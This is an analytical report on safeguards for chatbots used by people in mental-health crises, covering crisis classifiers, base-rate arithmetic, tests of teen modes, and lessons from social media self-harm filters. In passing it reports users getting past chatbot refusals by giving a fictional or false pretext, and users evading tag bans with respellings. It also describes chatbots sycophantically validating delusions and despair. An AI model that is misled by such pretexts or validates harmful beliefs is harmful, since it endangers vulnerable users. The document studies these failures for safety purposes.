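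These are stated policies, which are little evidence of performance. Saltz and Leibowicz found less consistent documentation of how companies detect a crisis and judge whether their response worked. Workshop participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for each company to grade itself by its own criteria.

### Do the layers cover different failures?

An extra layer is useful only to the extent that it catches what the others miss. A filter might catch 90% of dangerous replies overall but very few of those that a well-trained model still produces, because those are harder to detect.

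Sometimes the layers complement each other. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's refusals by disguising why he was asking. Because Anthropic's classifier also flags fiction about suicide, a banner might appear even when a fictional pretext has misled the model. But the banner wouldn't remove a harmful answer. That would require a filter that can block replies, like OpenAI's.

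Delusions have far fewer safeguards, and here the developers' own choices support the critics. Anthropic describes a classifier and banner for suicide and self-harm, but its measures against encouraging delusions are training and testing. Similarly, for the sleepless driver who believed he was invincible, OpenAI proposed an update to GPT-5 that would ground such a person in reality. OpenAI's safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A user who is becoming delusional but mentions none of these may have only the model's training to protect her, apart from break reminders and the system prompt.

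Guardrails also cover only the product they are built into. Anthropic licenses Claude to other companies, as Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, and the protocol describes automated detection in Anthropic's own consumer app. Another company's chatbot built on Claude would have the trained dispositions, but it would have a banner only if someone added one. Meta leaves a similar choice to developers who use Llama. Retraining has the advantage of carrying over to other companies' products, which the developers' case tends to leave out.

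### Does a flag lead to action?

Detecting a crisis helps only if it leads to action, and Adam Raine's parents allege that 377 messages were flagged without any action being taken. To test whether ChatGPT for Teens does better, researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but the parents' accounts received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, and the institute concluded that they probably depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

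OpenAI disputes this. It says alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the testing may have ended before then. It also says a technical problem may have delayed messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

Both explanations fit what the researchers saw, because the new accounts had no history and, if OpenAI is right, no active alerts. A better test would be to link an account, wait a few days without discussing anything sensitive, and then send an explicit message. If an alert arrived, OpenAI's explanation would look right. Even then, alerts would not work for several hours after linking, and some parents presumably link accounts because they are already worried.

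The delay in activating alerts can't explain the institute's other results, since a crisis referral in the chat doesn't depend on a parent's account. A panel of three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 test prompts needed a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of these before the teen mode launched and 23% afterward, Engadget reports. Referrals to a specific kind of medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The new mode didn't necessarily cause these declines, since OpenAI may have changed other things in the same weeks, but the additional safeguards didn't prevent them.

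Some of the test results were good. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said that answers in crisis situations had become shorter and generally better in substance, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The chatbot also refused sexual role-play. The institute gets some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, and its parent organization sponsored Adam's Law, so it has competing interests.

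The age check had a problem too. Testers using accounts registered to adults told ChatGPT they were 13, and it acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen mode, even after many days.

### Releasing a model with known flaws

Critics also say that guardrails give a company an excuse to release a model it knows is unsafe. The eight states that sued in October allege that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI undermined safety for profit while leading people to believe it tested ChatGPT adequately, the Associated Press reports. Arizona alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "put profits over safety" in its rush to launch, according to KJZZ's *Mayes sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes Arizona kids to serious harms* (2026).

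*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that "no system can be perfect" and that it will keep adding safeguards. Every chatbot does have known flaws, so a rule against releasing flawed models would ban all of them. But a developer could use the same reply to defend almost any release, however bad the model. It also needs to show that its guardrails cover the particular flaws it knows about.

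Anthropic gives an example from outside mental health. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in testing that the tool could help people produce spam. It built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts, so a guardrail against the known flaw was in place before the release. OpenAI, by contrast, released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts and edited the system prompt only afterward.

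An unreliable guardrail can also be worse than none. The Youth AI Safety Institute worries that the teen mode could give parents "false confidence". A mother who expects an alert may check on her son less often, and if the alert never comes, he is less safe than he would be without the feature. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes. The mother can't tell from that general warning how often an alert will fail to arrive.

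## Can a classifier find the person in crisis?

How often an alert fails to arrive depends first on the classifier behind it, as does the performance of most other guardrails.

### How developers build a crisis classifier

Developers begin by defining risk. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories for users' messages, which psychologists helped the digital health company Sword Health set: safe, self-harm, and harm to others. It counts depression, past trauma and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work" as safe, because a therapist would normally keep talking in these cases. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) divides risk more finely, separating a passive wish to die from an active plan, and a current danger from a past one. Neither scheme has a category for delusions or for dependence on a chatbot, so even an accurate classifier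 built on either scheme would not flag these problems.

The developer then needs labelled examples. Real crisis conversations are rare and private, so Sword's researchers wrote roughly 300 scenarios and had one language model play the patient and another the therapist. A third model labelled each of the patient's messages after reading the whole conversation, including later messages that a live classifier couldn't see. The researchers then trained small classifiers on these examples to score each new message.

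To test the classifiers, ten psychologists played patients in chats with a therapy chatbot, and three others labelled the messages. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.982, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen risky message higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The developer must pick a threshold above which a classifier's score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity (the share of true cases the classifier flags) but lowers specificity (the share of non-cases it does not flag). The right setting depends on what a flag triggers. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, distinguishes three responses: continue as normal, show crisis resources and continue, or block the conversation with a fixed message.

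A flag can also change the chatbot's reply. In a later Sword system, a classifier passes suspicious messages to a reasoning model for a second check. If that model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot a clinical protocol to follow. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), psychologists judged the results in simulated conversations. The estimated chance of a proper response to risk rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. Sword's staff ran most of the study, and language models simulated the patients. Still, the gain came without retraining the chatbots, which supports the developers' view that a guardrail can do more than display a banner.

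### One message or the whole conversation

Sword's first classifier scores only the user's latest message but reads the earlier conversation as context, because "Nobody would miss me" means something different after an hour of hopeless messages than after a joke about skipping a party. In its test set, psychologists marked 3.7% of 1,134 messages as risky, but 25.4% of the 67 conversations contained at least one. A typical risky conversation therefore had two or three risky messages out of about 17, so someone who checked a few at random would often find none.

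A classifier that reads the whole conversation also has to identify when the risk begins. Areias and colleagues had five psychologists label 662 simulated conversations. The psychologists mostly agreed on which conversations contained risk and often flagged the same message, but when they flagged different messages, they were about two turns apart on average. The system's first flag also differed from theirs by an average of 1.9 turns, although the typical difference was zero. A two-turn delay could matter a great deal if one of those turns is a request for dangerous information, though it hardly matters for a parental alert that takes an hour.

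In Sword's study, performance didn't fall in longer conversations, but the longest category started at 19 turns. Adam Raine's conversations went on for months. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a detector could connect remarks made months apart, which is what OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to do.

Most other researchers' tests have been easier still. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that many evaluations give the model a single message that states a clear concern, even though risk may show only when several signs are taken together. A user might mention losing a job and then ask a factual question that would look harmless on its own.

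### The base-rate problem

Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The 0.07% amounted to 560,000 people at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. In February 2026, OpenAI published a new user count but no new prevalence estimates.

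Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for suicidal planning, and a developer runs it on 100,000 users for a week:

- 150 users are true cases, of whom it flags 135 and misses 15.
- 99,850 users are not, and it wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

Only 135 of about 1,135 flags are right, or roughly one in eight. In general, if *p* is the base rate (how common true cases are), the share of flags that are right is

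sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

When *p* is tiny, specificity affects the share of flags that are correct far more than sensitivity does. In this example, raising sensitivity to 100% would add 15 true flags, and only about 13% of all flags would be correct. If specificity rose to 99.9% instead, false alarms would fall to about 100 and more than half the flags would be correct.

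The 99% also has to hold for a user's whole week, which is much harder than for one message. Suppose a user who is not in crisis sends 50 messages in a week, and the classifier flags one harmless message in a thousand. If its errors were independent, she would have about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors would probably cluster in certain users, such as novelists and nurses, so fewer users would be flagged, but those users would be flagged repeatedly.

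OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing its system to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. The prevalence figures also depend on detection. If OpenAI's measurement wrongly counted one user in a thousand and the company didn't correct for this, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

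*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in real conversations. A model screening 600 random conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash had 99.2% specificity, but only 6 of its 11 flags were correct.

### What a flag can trigger

If one flag in eight is correct, a developer can reasonably show a hotline banner on every flag, since most people who don't need it can ignore it, but calling the police on every flag would be indefensible. Among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the classifier in the example would correctly flag about 1.2 million people a week and wrongly flag about 9 million. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each case, OpenAI would need more than 20,000 full-time reviewers.

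A developer who wants to alert a parent or a trusted contact therefore has to be more selective. With a higher threshold, the classifier might have 50% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity. Per 100,000 users, it would then correctly flag 75 people in danger and wrongly flag about 50 others, so 60% of its flags would be right, but it would miss half the people in danger. Waiting for repeated signs has a similar effect. The Youth AI Safety Institute suspected that alerts in ChatGPT for Teens depend on weeks of sensitive conversations. If so, many parents would avoid a false alarm, but a teenager who mentions a crisis only once would not trigger an alert.

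A second check is a better way to raise precision (the share of flags that are right) because it may lose few true cases. When Areias and colleagues added the reasoning model to their classifier, specificity on a set of human-written prompts rose from 90.0% to 98.4%, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. At a base rate of 0.15%, that would cut false alarms per 100,000 users from about 10,000 to 1,600 and miss one or two more true cases. Even then, only about one flag in thirteen would be right.

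### How well existing detectors perform

General moderation filters look for many kinds of forbidden content, while purpose-built detectors look only for crises. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared a crisis filter from Verily, a health technology company, with two general filters. They tested the filters on 1,800 simulated messages of their own and 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset. The table adds results for Sword's two-stage system. The table's last column applies the formula above to each pair of scores. This comparison is rough because the detectors cover more kinds of risk than suicidal planning.

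| Detector | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that would be right at a 0.15% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Verily's simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 39% |
| OpenAI moderation | NVIDIA messages | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1.3% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Verily's simulated messages | 75.9% | 75.6% | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA messages | 90.7% | 88.6% | 1.2% |
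| Verily crisis filter | Verily's simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16% |
| Verily crisis filter | NVIDIA messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| Sword two-stage system | NVIDIA prompts (a different selection) | 87.7% | 98.4% | 8% |
| Sword two-stage system | Simulated conversations | 92% | 85% | 0.9% |

The purpose-built filter clearly missed fewer crises than OpenAI's, which missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages in Verily's set. OpenAI's filter missed so many partly because the set includes categories, such as neglect, that a general filter may not cover. Its sensitivity ranged from about 10% for one kind of crisis to 92% for another.

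The specificity figures in the table are the less certain ones. The harmless messages in Verily's set were about things like appointments, insurance and prescriptions, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. On the NVIDIA messages, the Verily filter's specificity fell to 85.9%. Chatbot users also write sad poems, argue about euthanasia and describe old griefs, and a detector that has never been tested on such conversations might have lower specificity on them than on either set of messages. Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms rule out fully automatic use and that people should check the flags.

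Sword's specificity was only 85%, mostly because of false alarms about harm to others. For self-harm alone, the reported specificity rounds to 100%, but that result rests on at most 376 conversations. If a detector makes no errors in *n* cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 0.8%, or 800 false alarms per 100,000 users. Showing that a detector is precise enough for ChatGPT would require testing it on many thousands of harmless conversations.

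Detecting risk is also easier than grading it. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a suicide forum into four levels, from a mention of suicide without personal risk to an actual or imminent attempt. The researchers scored detectors by F1, which combines sensitivity and precision into a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's filter separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones well, with an F1 of 0.86. Averaged over all four levels, its F1 was only 0.40, mainly because it rated too many posts as attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model given a psychiatrist's written criteria, averaged 0.56.

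The same psychiatrist wrote the criteria and labelled the posts, which probably favors the model that was given the criteria. But no method did well at the second level, which covers hopelessness, feeling like a burden and passive wishes to die. The best F1 there was 0.32. The user who writes that nobody would miss her probably belongs at this level, where a clinician would want to talk with her and plan for her safety rather than send an ambulance. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but a filter with only a yes-or-no output measures very little.

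Large language models do better as detectors when the categories are clear. Clinicians labelled the 600 posts in CRADLE Bench for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse and sexual violence, and Claude Sonnet 4 got every label right on 82% of the posts. A majority vote among Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this to 85%. Gemini returned no valid answer for 14 posts because a filter against prohibited content blocked them. In a live product, the same failure would block messages that the detector is meant to find.

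### Harm without alarming words

All of these detectors check what the user writes, but if the harm comes from the chatbot, it makes sense to check its replies too. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, built a small classifier that reads only a chatbot's replies, one at a time, and looks for encouragement of suicide or instructions for it. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples and a sensitivity of about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases. The classifier can run on an ordinary computer, so cost is not a good reason to leave it out. But it could miss a reply that gently agrees that life is pointless, since such a reply may contain neither encouragement nor instructions.

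*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents GAUGE, a method meant to detect this kind of reply. Before a language model writes each word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. GAUGE takes the probabilities of a fixed list of emotional words, including words the model never writes, and averages them over the reply to produce a kind of emotional profile.

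The researchers first calibrated GAUGE on conversations that other researchers had labelled safe or harmful. They adjusted a reference profile toward the profile of each harmful conversation and away from that of each safe one. GAUGE then measures how closely the direction of a new reply's profile matches that of the reference. It needs no second model and adds only 2% to 3% to the running time, but it requires access to the chatbot's probabilities, which the developer always has and outsiders often lack.

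On test conversations in which the harm depended mostly on context, GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier. At 0.67, GAUGE would still rank a harmless conversation above a harmful one about a third of the time, and at a base rate of 0.15% it would be nearly useless as an alarm. On 299 requests unsuitable for children, GAUGE missed 6%, compared with 97% for Llama Guard, but that test counted only misses, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

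Park and colleagues also point out that "I understand why you feel hopeless" could set off GAUGE, although a good therapist might say that. It measures the emotional direction of a reply and can't distinguish comfort from harmful agreement. It also tracks drift within one reply, whereas the families describe drift over weeks. A developer could track the scores over a longer period, but the researchers didn't test this.

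Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that filters with fixed categories will miss harm that builds up over a series of individually acceptable replies. They propose another kind of external guardrail, in which a second model monitors the whole interaction, checks each proposed reply against written rules, and can have the chatbot rewrite it. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools, so its performance in a suicidal or psychotic crisis is unknown. But their design shows that missing gradual harm is a weakness of filters that check replies one at a time, and not necessarily of all guardrails.

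### Which of the five failures leave recognizable text?

Classifiers can detect the harm in two of the five failures in the Raine case, contrary to critics' claim that they miss the harm that matters. One failure is giving dangerous information, which an output filter can recognize in the chatbot's reply. The other is failing to act after the system has detected risk, which Adam's parents allege happened with 377 messages.

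Much of the failure to detect risk looks fixable without changing the chatbot. OpenAI's general filter missed more than half of Verily's crisis messages, most of them explicit, while a purpose-built filter caught nearly all of them. But passive and indirect statements remain hard for every detector, and a person who decides to hide her intentions may leave no text to detect.

The critics have a stronger case on validation and isolation. OpenAI's prevalence figures show that it can label possible psychosis, mania and emotional attachment at least well enough to estimate how common they are, so users' messages contain some sign of these states. But if 0.07% of users are affected, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right about only one flag in seventeen. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the chatbot is making the user's state worse. A classifier would have to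 judge the chatbot's replies to show that, and training one requires people to agree on which replies are bad.

Clinicians agree less when they rate chatbot replies than when they rate risk. When two more psychiatrists independently rated 20 of the posts in Krishnan and colleagues' study, no two ratings of the same post differed by more than one level. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritized safety and others prioritized engagement or cultural context. OpenAI's own clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. These studies used different scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a validation detector would start from much less reliable labels than a suicide detector.

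Retraining has the same difficulty, since a developer who trains a model to validate less also needs people to judge which replies validate too much. But it avoids the base-rate problem because it changes how the model tends to respond in every conversation, whereas a classifier has to pick out one conversation in hundreds before a guardrail can act.

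## What social media's self-harm filters showed

Some real users try to escape detection, but the people who wrote test messages for crisis classifiers mostly did not. Social media companies have far more experience with such users than chatbot developers do. Since 2012, these companies have tried to restrict posts about eating disorders and self-harm, often against the wishes of people looking for those posts.

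### The tag bans of 2012

Some people with eating disorders use social media to present the illness as a way of life, and researchers call their communities pro-eating-disorder. In February 2012, a Huffington Post writer described such blogs on Tumblr, and other publications soon criticized Instagram and Pinterest too. By May, all three platforms had announced restrictions (Gerrard, 2018, *Beyond the hashtag*).

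The restrictions applied to hashtags, the labels users attach to posts so others can find them. When someone searched for certain tags, the platforms showed a public service message. Instagram also blocked the results of some searches, while Tumblr let users scroll past the message to the posts. Tags were convenient to restrict because users had already labelled the posts. Without tags, a human moderator had to decide in a few seconds whether a picture of a thin body came from a fitness account or a pro-eating-disorder one.

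Users responded by respelling the tags. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor et al., 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, a period that began before the restrictions. It identified altered versions of 17 tags that Instagram had banned or restricted, and compared posts using these variants with the rest. Each tag had about 40 variants on average, and the variants grew more complex over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used them. Posts with the variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider eating disorder community did, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

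The full headline of that announcement also says that banning words makes things worse, but the data can't show that. The most committed users had the most reason to learn new spellings, so posts with the variants might have been more severe even if the ban hadn't changed anyone's behavior. The ban may also have kept out people who never learned the new spellings, and a study of those who stayed can't include them. Gerrard thinks the ban's real purpose was to protect people at risk of joining rather than those already inside. The study does establish that the ban failed to close the communities down.

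Moderation that misses some harmful content may still be better than very little moderation. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. People voiced concerns and sought support in similar ways on all three, but on Twitter/X, where moderation was weaker, toxic echo chambers formed and amplified pro-anorexia messages. The platforms differ in many ways besides moderation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

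Chancellor's team suggested leaving the tags searchable but adding links to help organizations on the results page. They also proposed that Instagram's search box offer terms related to recovery instead of similar tags. The second change would address the platform's own suggestions, which turned out to be a large part of the problem.

### Communities without tags

Some users gave up tags or never relied on them. To find their posts, Gerrard opened new accounts and avoided tag searches. On Instagram she searched for people and found 96 accounts related to eating disorders, 74 of them public. Of the 1,612 posts she read there, 561 had tags. On Tumblr she followed eating disorders as topics and let the site suggest blogs. She read 20 posts from each of 50 blogs, and 218 of those 1,000 posts had tags.

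Across both sites, 70% of the posts had no tag for a filter to act on. Members recognized one another by subtler signs in their profiles and pictures. Some added disclaimers denying any interest in promoting eating disorders, which Gerrard reads partly as an attempt to reassure moderators. Many posts from ordinary accounts presumably lack tags too, and Gerrard had no such accounts for comparison, so her figures can't show how many people dropped tags because of the ban.

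Her other finding, that all three platforms began to offer her the material they were restricting, is more relevant to chatbots. This happened even though she posted nothing, followed no users and liked no posts. Instagram recommended similar posts after she saved some. Pinterest emailed her almost daily, and while she was browsing boards about eating disorders, it suggested searches about death and suicide. When she followed bulimia as a topic, Tumblr promised to send her "all the best things" about it, directly beneath a message offering emotional support.

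These suggestions came from recommendation systems, which choose the posts each user sees. They typically estimate which posts a user is likely to engage with and rank those higher. A tag ban doesn't change those estimates. Someone already immersed in such a network doesn't need to search, so she may never see the blocked results or the public service message.

### Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100, about a dozen a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. *Molly's Inquest*, the Molly Rose Foundation's summary of the evidence at her inquest, gives these figures. Her family set up the foundation after her death.

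When the case became widely known in early 2019, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promised to address the risks that had contributed to her death. That February, Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. It still allowed milder posts, partly to avoid isolating people who were struggling, but said it would stop showing those posts in search results and recommendations.

The inquest followed in September 2022. An English coroner establishes how someone died and does not decide who is legally liable. The senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that online material had contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way". He found that the platforms' algorithms led to binges of images, videos and text, "some of which were selected and provided without Molly requesting them", as quoted by the family's lawyers in Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online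 safety* (2022). He also found that some of the content discouraged talking to people who might have helped, much as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did.

It is unclear how much of the material came from recommendations. Walker said only that "some" did. Police told the inquest that Instagram's algorithm had recommended 476 accounts to Molly, of which 34, or about 7%, had sad or depressive content, Campaign Asia reported. Pinterest had sent her an email offering "10 depression pins you might like". But the 2,100 posts are ones she responded to, and the count doesn't separate those she looked for from those Instagram offered her.

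Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. Elizabeth Lagone, head of health and wellbeing at Meta, which owns Instagram, said that most of the posts were safe and that people should be able to express the feelings in them. She conceded that two posts shown at the inquest had broken Instagram's rules. If she was right about the rules, even a filter that enforced them perfectly would have removed few of the posts Molly saw. A child psychiatrist who reviewed the material testified that it would have made Molly feel more hopeless. Many of the posts may have been harmful only because she saw so many of them, and a chatbot's repeated agreement can do harm in the same way.

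In October 2022, Walker urged the companies to separate content for adults from content for children and to review their algorithms, according to ITV News' *Social media firms should separate content for adults and children* (2022). Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter default settings, in September 2024.

### Tests of teen safeguards

A year later, Instagram's protections for teenagers did badly in an outside test. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports tests by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group. They set up accounts as teenagers, parents and hostile adults, and tried 47 safety tools. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as Meta advertised.

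All eight tools meant to limit sensitive content failed. With the strictest settings on, Instagram still recommended posts about self-harm and body image to the test accounts, and tapping "not interested" made little difference. Search protections often failed when the testers misspelled a word slightly. In one case, Meta's AI assistant identified a misspelled search as being about eating disorders, but the results on the same screen listed accounts promoting them.

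Fairplay also cites a test by the Molly Rose Foundation, which opened an account as a 15-year-old girl. The foundation judged that 97% of the short videos Instagram recommended to the account contained material likely to be harmful, especially in large amounts. The test used a single account, and the result depends on how broadly one defines harm. Meta rejected the foundation's conclusions and called its methods limited. Meta also said the Fairplay report misrepresented the company's efforts on teen safety, according to The Independent.

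The next large test covered more platforms. From December 2025 to June 2026, the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern University, tested 86 safety features for young users. Scripps News' *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports that 35 worked as described and were realistic for a child to find and use. The failure rate was 73% on Snapchat, 66% on Instagram, 55% on YouTube and 50% on TikTok. All four platforms say they block children's searches for dangerous content and direct the children to support, but the researchers found that the blocks were inadequate.

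Some features failed this test because they were hard to find in the settings, even though they worked, as i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* explains. The researchers could not trigger nine others. They also left out parental controls, which the companies consider part of their protection. The companies mostly replied that their features work as intended or that the tests didn't resemble normal use. The second objection has some force for tests in which an adult tries to get around a restriction, but less for a teenager's misspelled search, which is normal use. Both groups of testers had support from organizations that campaign for children's safety online, so neither was neutral.

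Meta commissioned a test from Alice, a company that checks online safety systems. Alice found that Teen Accounts showed 68% less mature content on the default setting, and 96% less on the strictest, than a competitor's platform showed teenagers, according to Help Net Security's *Meta adds stricter guardrails for teen feeds* (2026). These results are consistent with the outside tests, because mature content is a much wider category than self-harm, and Teen Accounts can show far less of it than another platform does and still show a good deal.

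Alice's test also showed that a filter can improve. It found a few accounts that Instagram's detection had missed, and a second check confirmed that Meta's update had fixed this. Béjar found in March 2025 that adults could still start conversations with teenagers who didn't follow them, and Meta had fixed this by the summer. Both were specific faults that could be found and corrected one at a time, but filters based on categories need this kind of work indefinitely. For example, Instagram had already restricted videos of teenagers riding on the outside of subway trains, but its rules didn't cover the newer trend of doing the same on cars until Alice pointed it out.

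### Filtering what a recommender supplies

Respelled tags are the better-known result, but the filters also failed without anyone having to evade them. Molly received posts she hadn't requested, and Gerrard received recommendations after doing little more than looking. The platform was selecting the posts with one system while trying to remove some of them with another.

A filter in that position is weaker than its accuracy suggests. Suppose that 90 of every 100 posts a recommender selects for a certain teenager are harmful, and that a filter removes 90% of the harmful ones. Nine harmful posts and ten harmless ones get through. The app then fills the gaps with more posts from the same recommender, so about 47% of what she sees is harmful. If the recommender had selected only 10 harmful posts in 100, the same filter would have left her with about 1%. In general, if *h* is the harmful share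 of what the recommender selects and *f* is the share of harmful posts the filter catches, the harmful share of the feed is

*h*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *hf*).

The filter would have to catch more than 99% of harmful posts to bring them below 5% of the first teenager's feed. It would be easier to make the recommender select fewer of them.

Like a recommender, a chatbot can learn to supply what people respond to, and a person in despair may respond most to material that deepens the despair. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 learned partly from users' thumbs-up ratings, much as a recommender learns from likes and saves. The same arithmetic also applies to filtering a chatbot's replies. If a model validates a user's delusion in 90% of its replies, and a filter blocks nine in ten of those and has the same model write replacements, about 47% of the replies the user reads would still validate the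 delusion.

The developer could instead replace each blocked reply with a fixed message. Then only 9% of the replies the user reads would validate the delusion, but 81% would be the fixed message, and she would probably go elsewhere. If the model validated delusions in 1% of its replies, the same filter would reduce that to about 0.1%, and she would rarely see the fixed message. So a filter is most useful around a model that already behaves well. This favors retraining the model first, but it also supports the developers' view that a guardrail is worth adding afterward.

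Meta has begun to act on recommendations more directly. Instagram is testing limits on how often teenagers see the same kind of sensitive post, even when the posts break no rule, according to Flash.gr's Greek news report *Το Instagram δοκιμάζει νέο σύστημα περιορισμού πρόσβασης σε περιεχόμενο για τους νέους*. If similar posts keep appearing, the algorithm will show something different. This addresses repeated exposure, which rules about single posts miss. But the test is only starting, in selected markets. The history of social media therefore offers much better evidence that filters leave the supply of harmful posts in place than that changing the supply protects anyone.

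Meta's newest alerts, by contrast, still depend on what a teenager types. Broderick (2026) reports in *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens' suicide, self-harm searches* that since October 2026, parents who use Meta's supervision tools can learn that their child has repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms on Facebook or Instagram. These alerts would miss a teenager who receives posts about suicide or self-harm without searching for them, as Molly sometimes did.

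### How far the comparison holds for chatbots

Deliberate misspellings should be less effective against chatbot guardrails than they were against tag bans. The bans relied on lists of words, so changing one letter could defeat them, but a language model can usually interpret a misspelled sentence. Meta's assistant, for example, correctly interpreted the search that the ordinary filter on the same screen had missed. A chatbot's guardrail can also use the surrounding conversation as context, rather than checking a single label as a tag filter does.

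The audience is also different. A respelled tag on Instagram has to make sense to other members of the community, and researchers who spend enough time there can learn it. With a chatbot, only the model has to understand the user's message. If she invents a private code, as one user of the mental health chatbot Ash did with symbols, outsiders have no community to learn it from. In principle, a guardrail as capable as the chatbot could interpret any message the chatbot can, but a smaller classifier may miss some of them.

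Understanding language better doesn't help a model much when a user gives a false but harmless-sounding reason for a request. The reason can mislead the model, just as a disclaimer in a profile could mislead a moderator. This is close to what OpenAI's lawyers say Adam Raine did. The history of the tag bans is a fair warning of this problem, which arises mainly with people who want dangerous information or want to hide a plan.

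Users are much less likely to evade filters when the problem is delusions. A person who believes that she has made a great discovery has no reason to disguise it, and will probably describe it to the chatbot at length. Mathias Habib's family doesn't allege that he hid anything during his months of conversation about philosophy either. In such cases a filter needs to recognize that the chatbot's replies are harmful and keep up with a model that goes on producing them, much as Instagram's filters have to keep up with its recommender.

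Harmful content is harder to control on a chatbot than on social media. Instagram's recommender could only show Molly posts that people had already made for a general audience. A chatbot can keep writing new replies based on what a user has just told it, and these may fit her better. A platform that identifies a harmful picture can also add it to a database and automatically block later copies. This often won't work for a chatbot's replies, because the same wording may never recur.

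Privacy also removes most of the outside checks. Other users can report a post on Instagram, and Gerrard could read 2,612 posts without asking anyone's permission. Normally only the user and the developer's own systems see a ChatGPT conversation while it is going on. Researchers can pose as users, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did, but they can't search real conversations for what the filters missed. The inquest could examine what Molly had seen, but Meta handed over more than 1,200 of the Instagram posts only in the month before it began, nearly five years after her death.

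A chatbot developer has one advantage over a social media company because it trains the system that writes the replies. OpenAI can try to train the model behind ChatGPT not to write harmful ones. Instagram can change which posts it recommends, but some of its users will keep writing about self-harm whatever the rules are.

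## Does sending the conversation to a reasoning model help?

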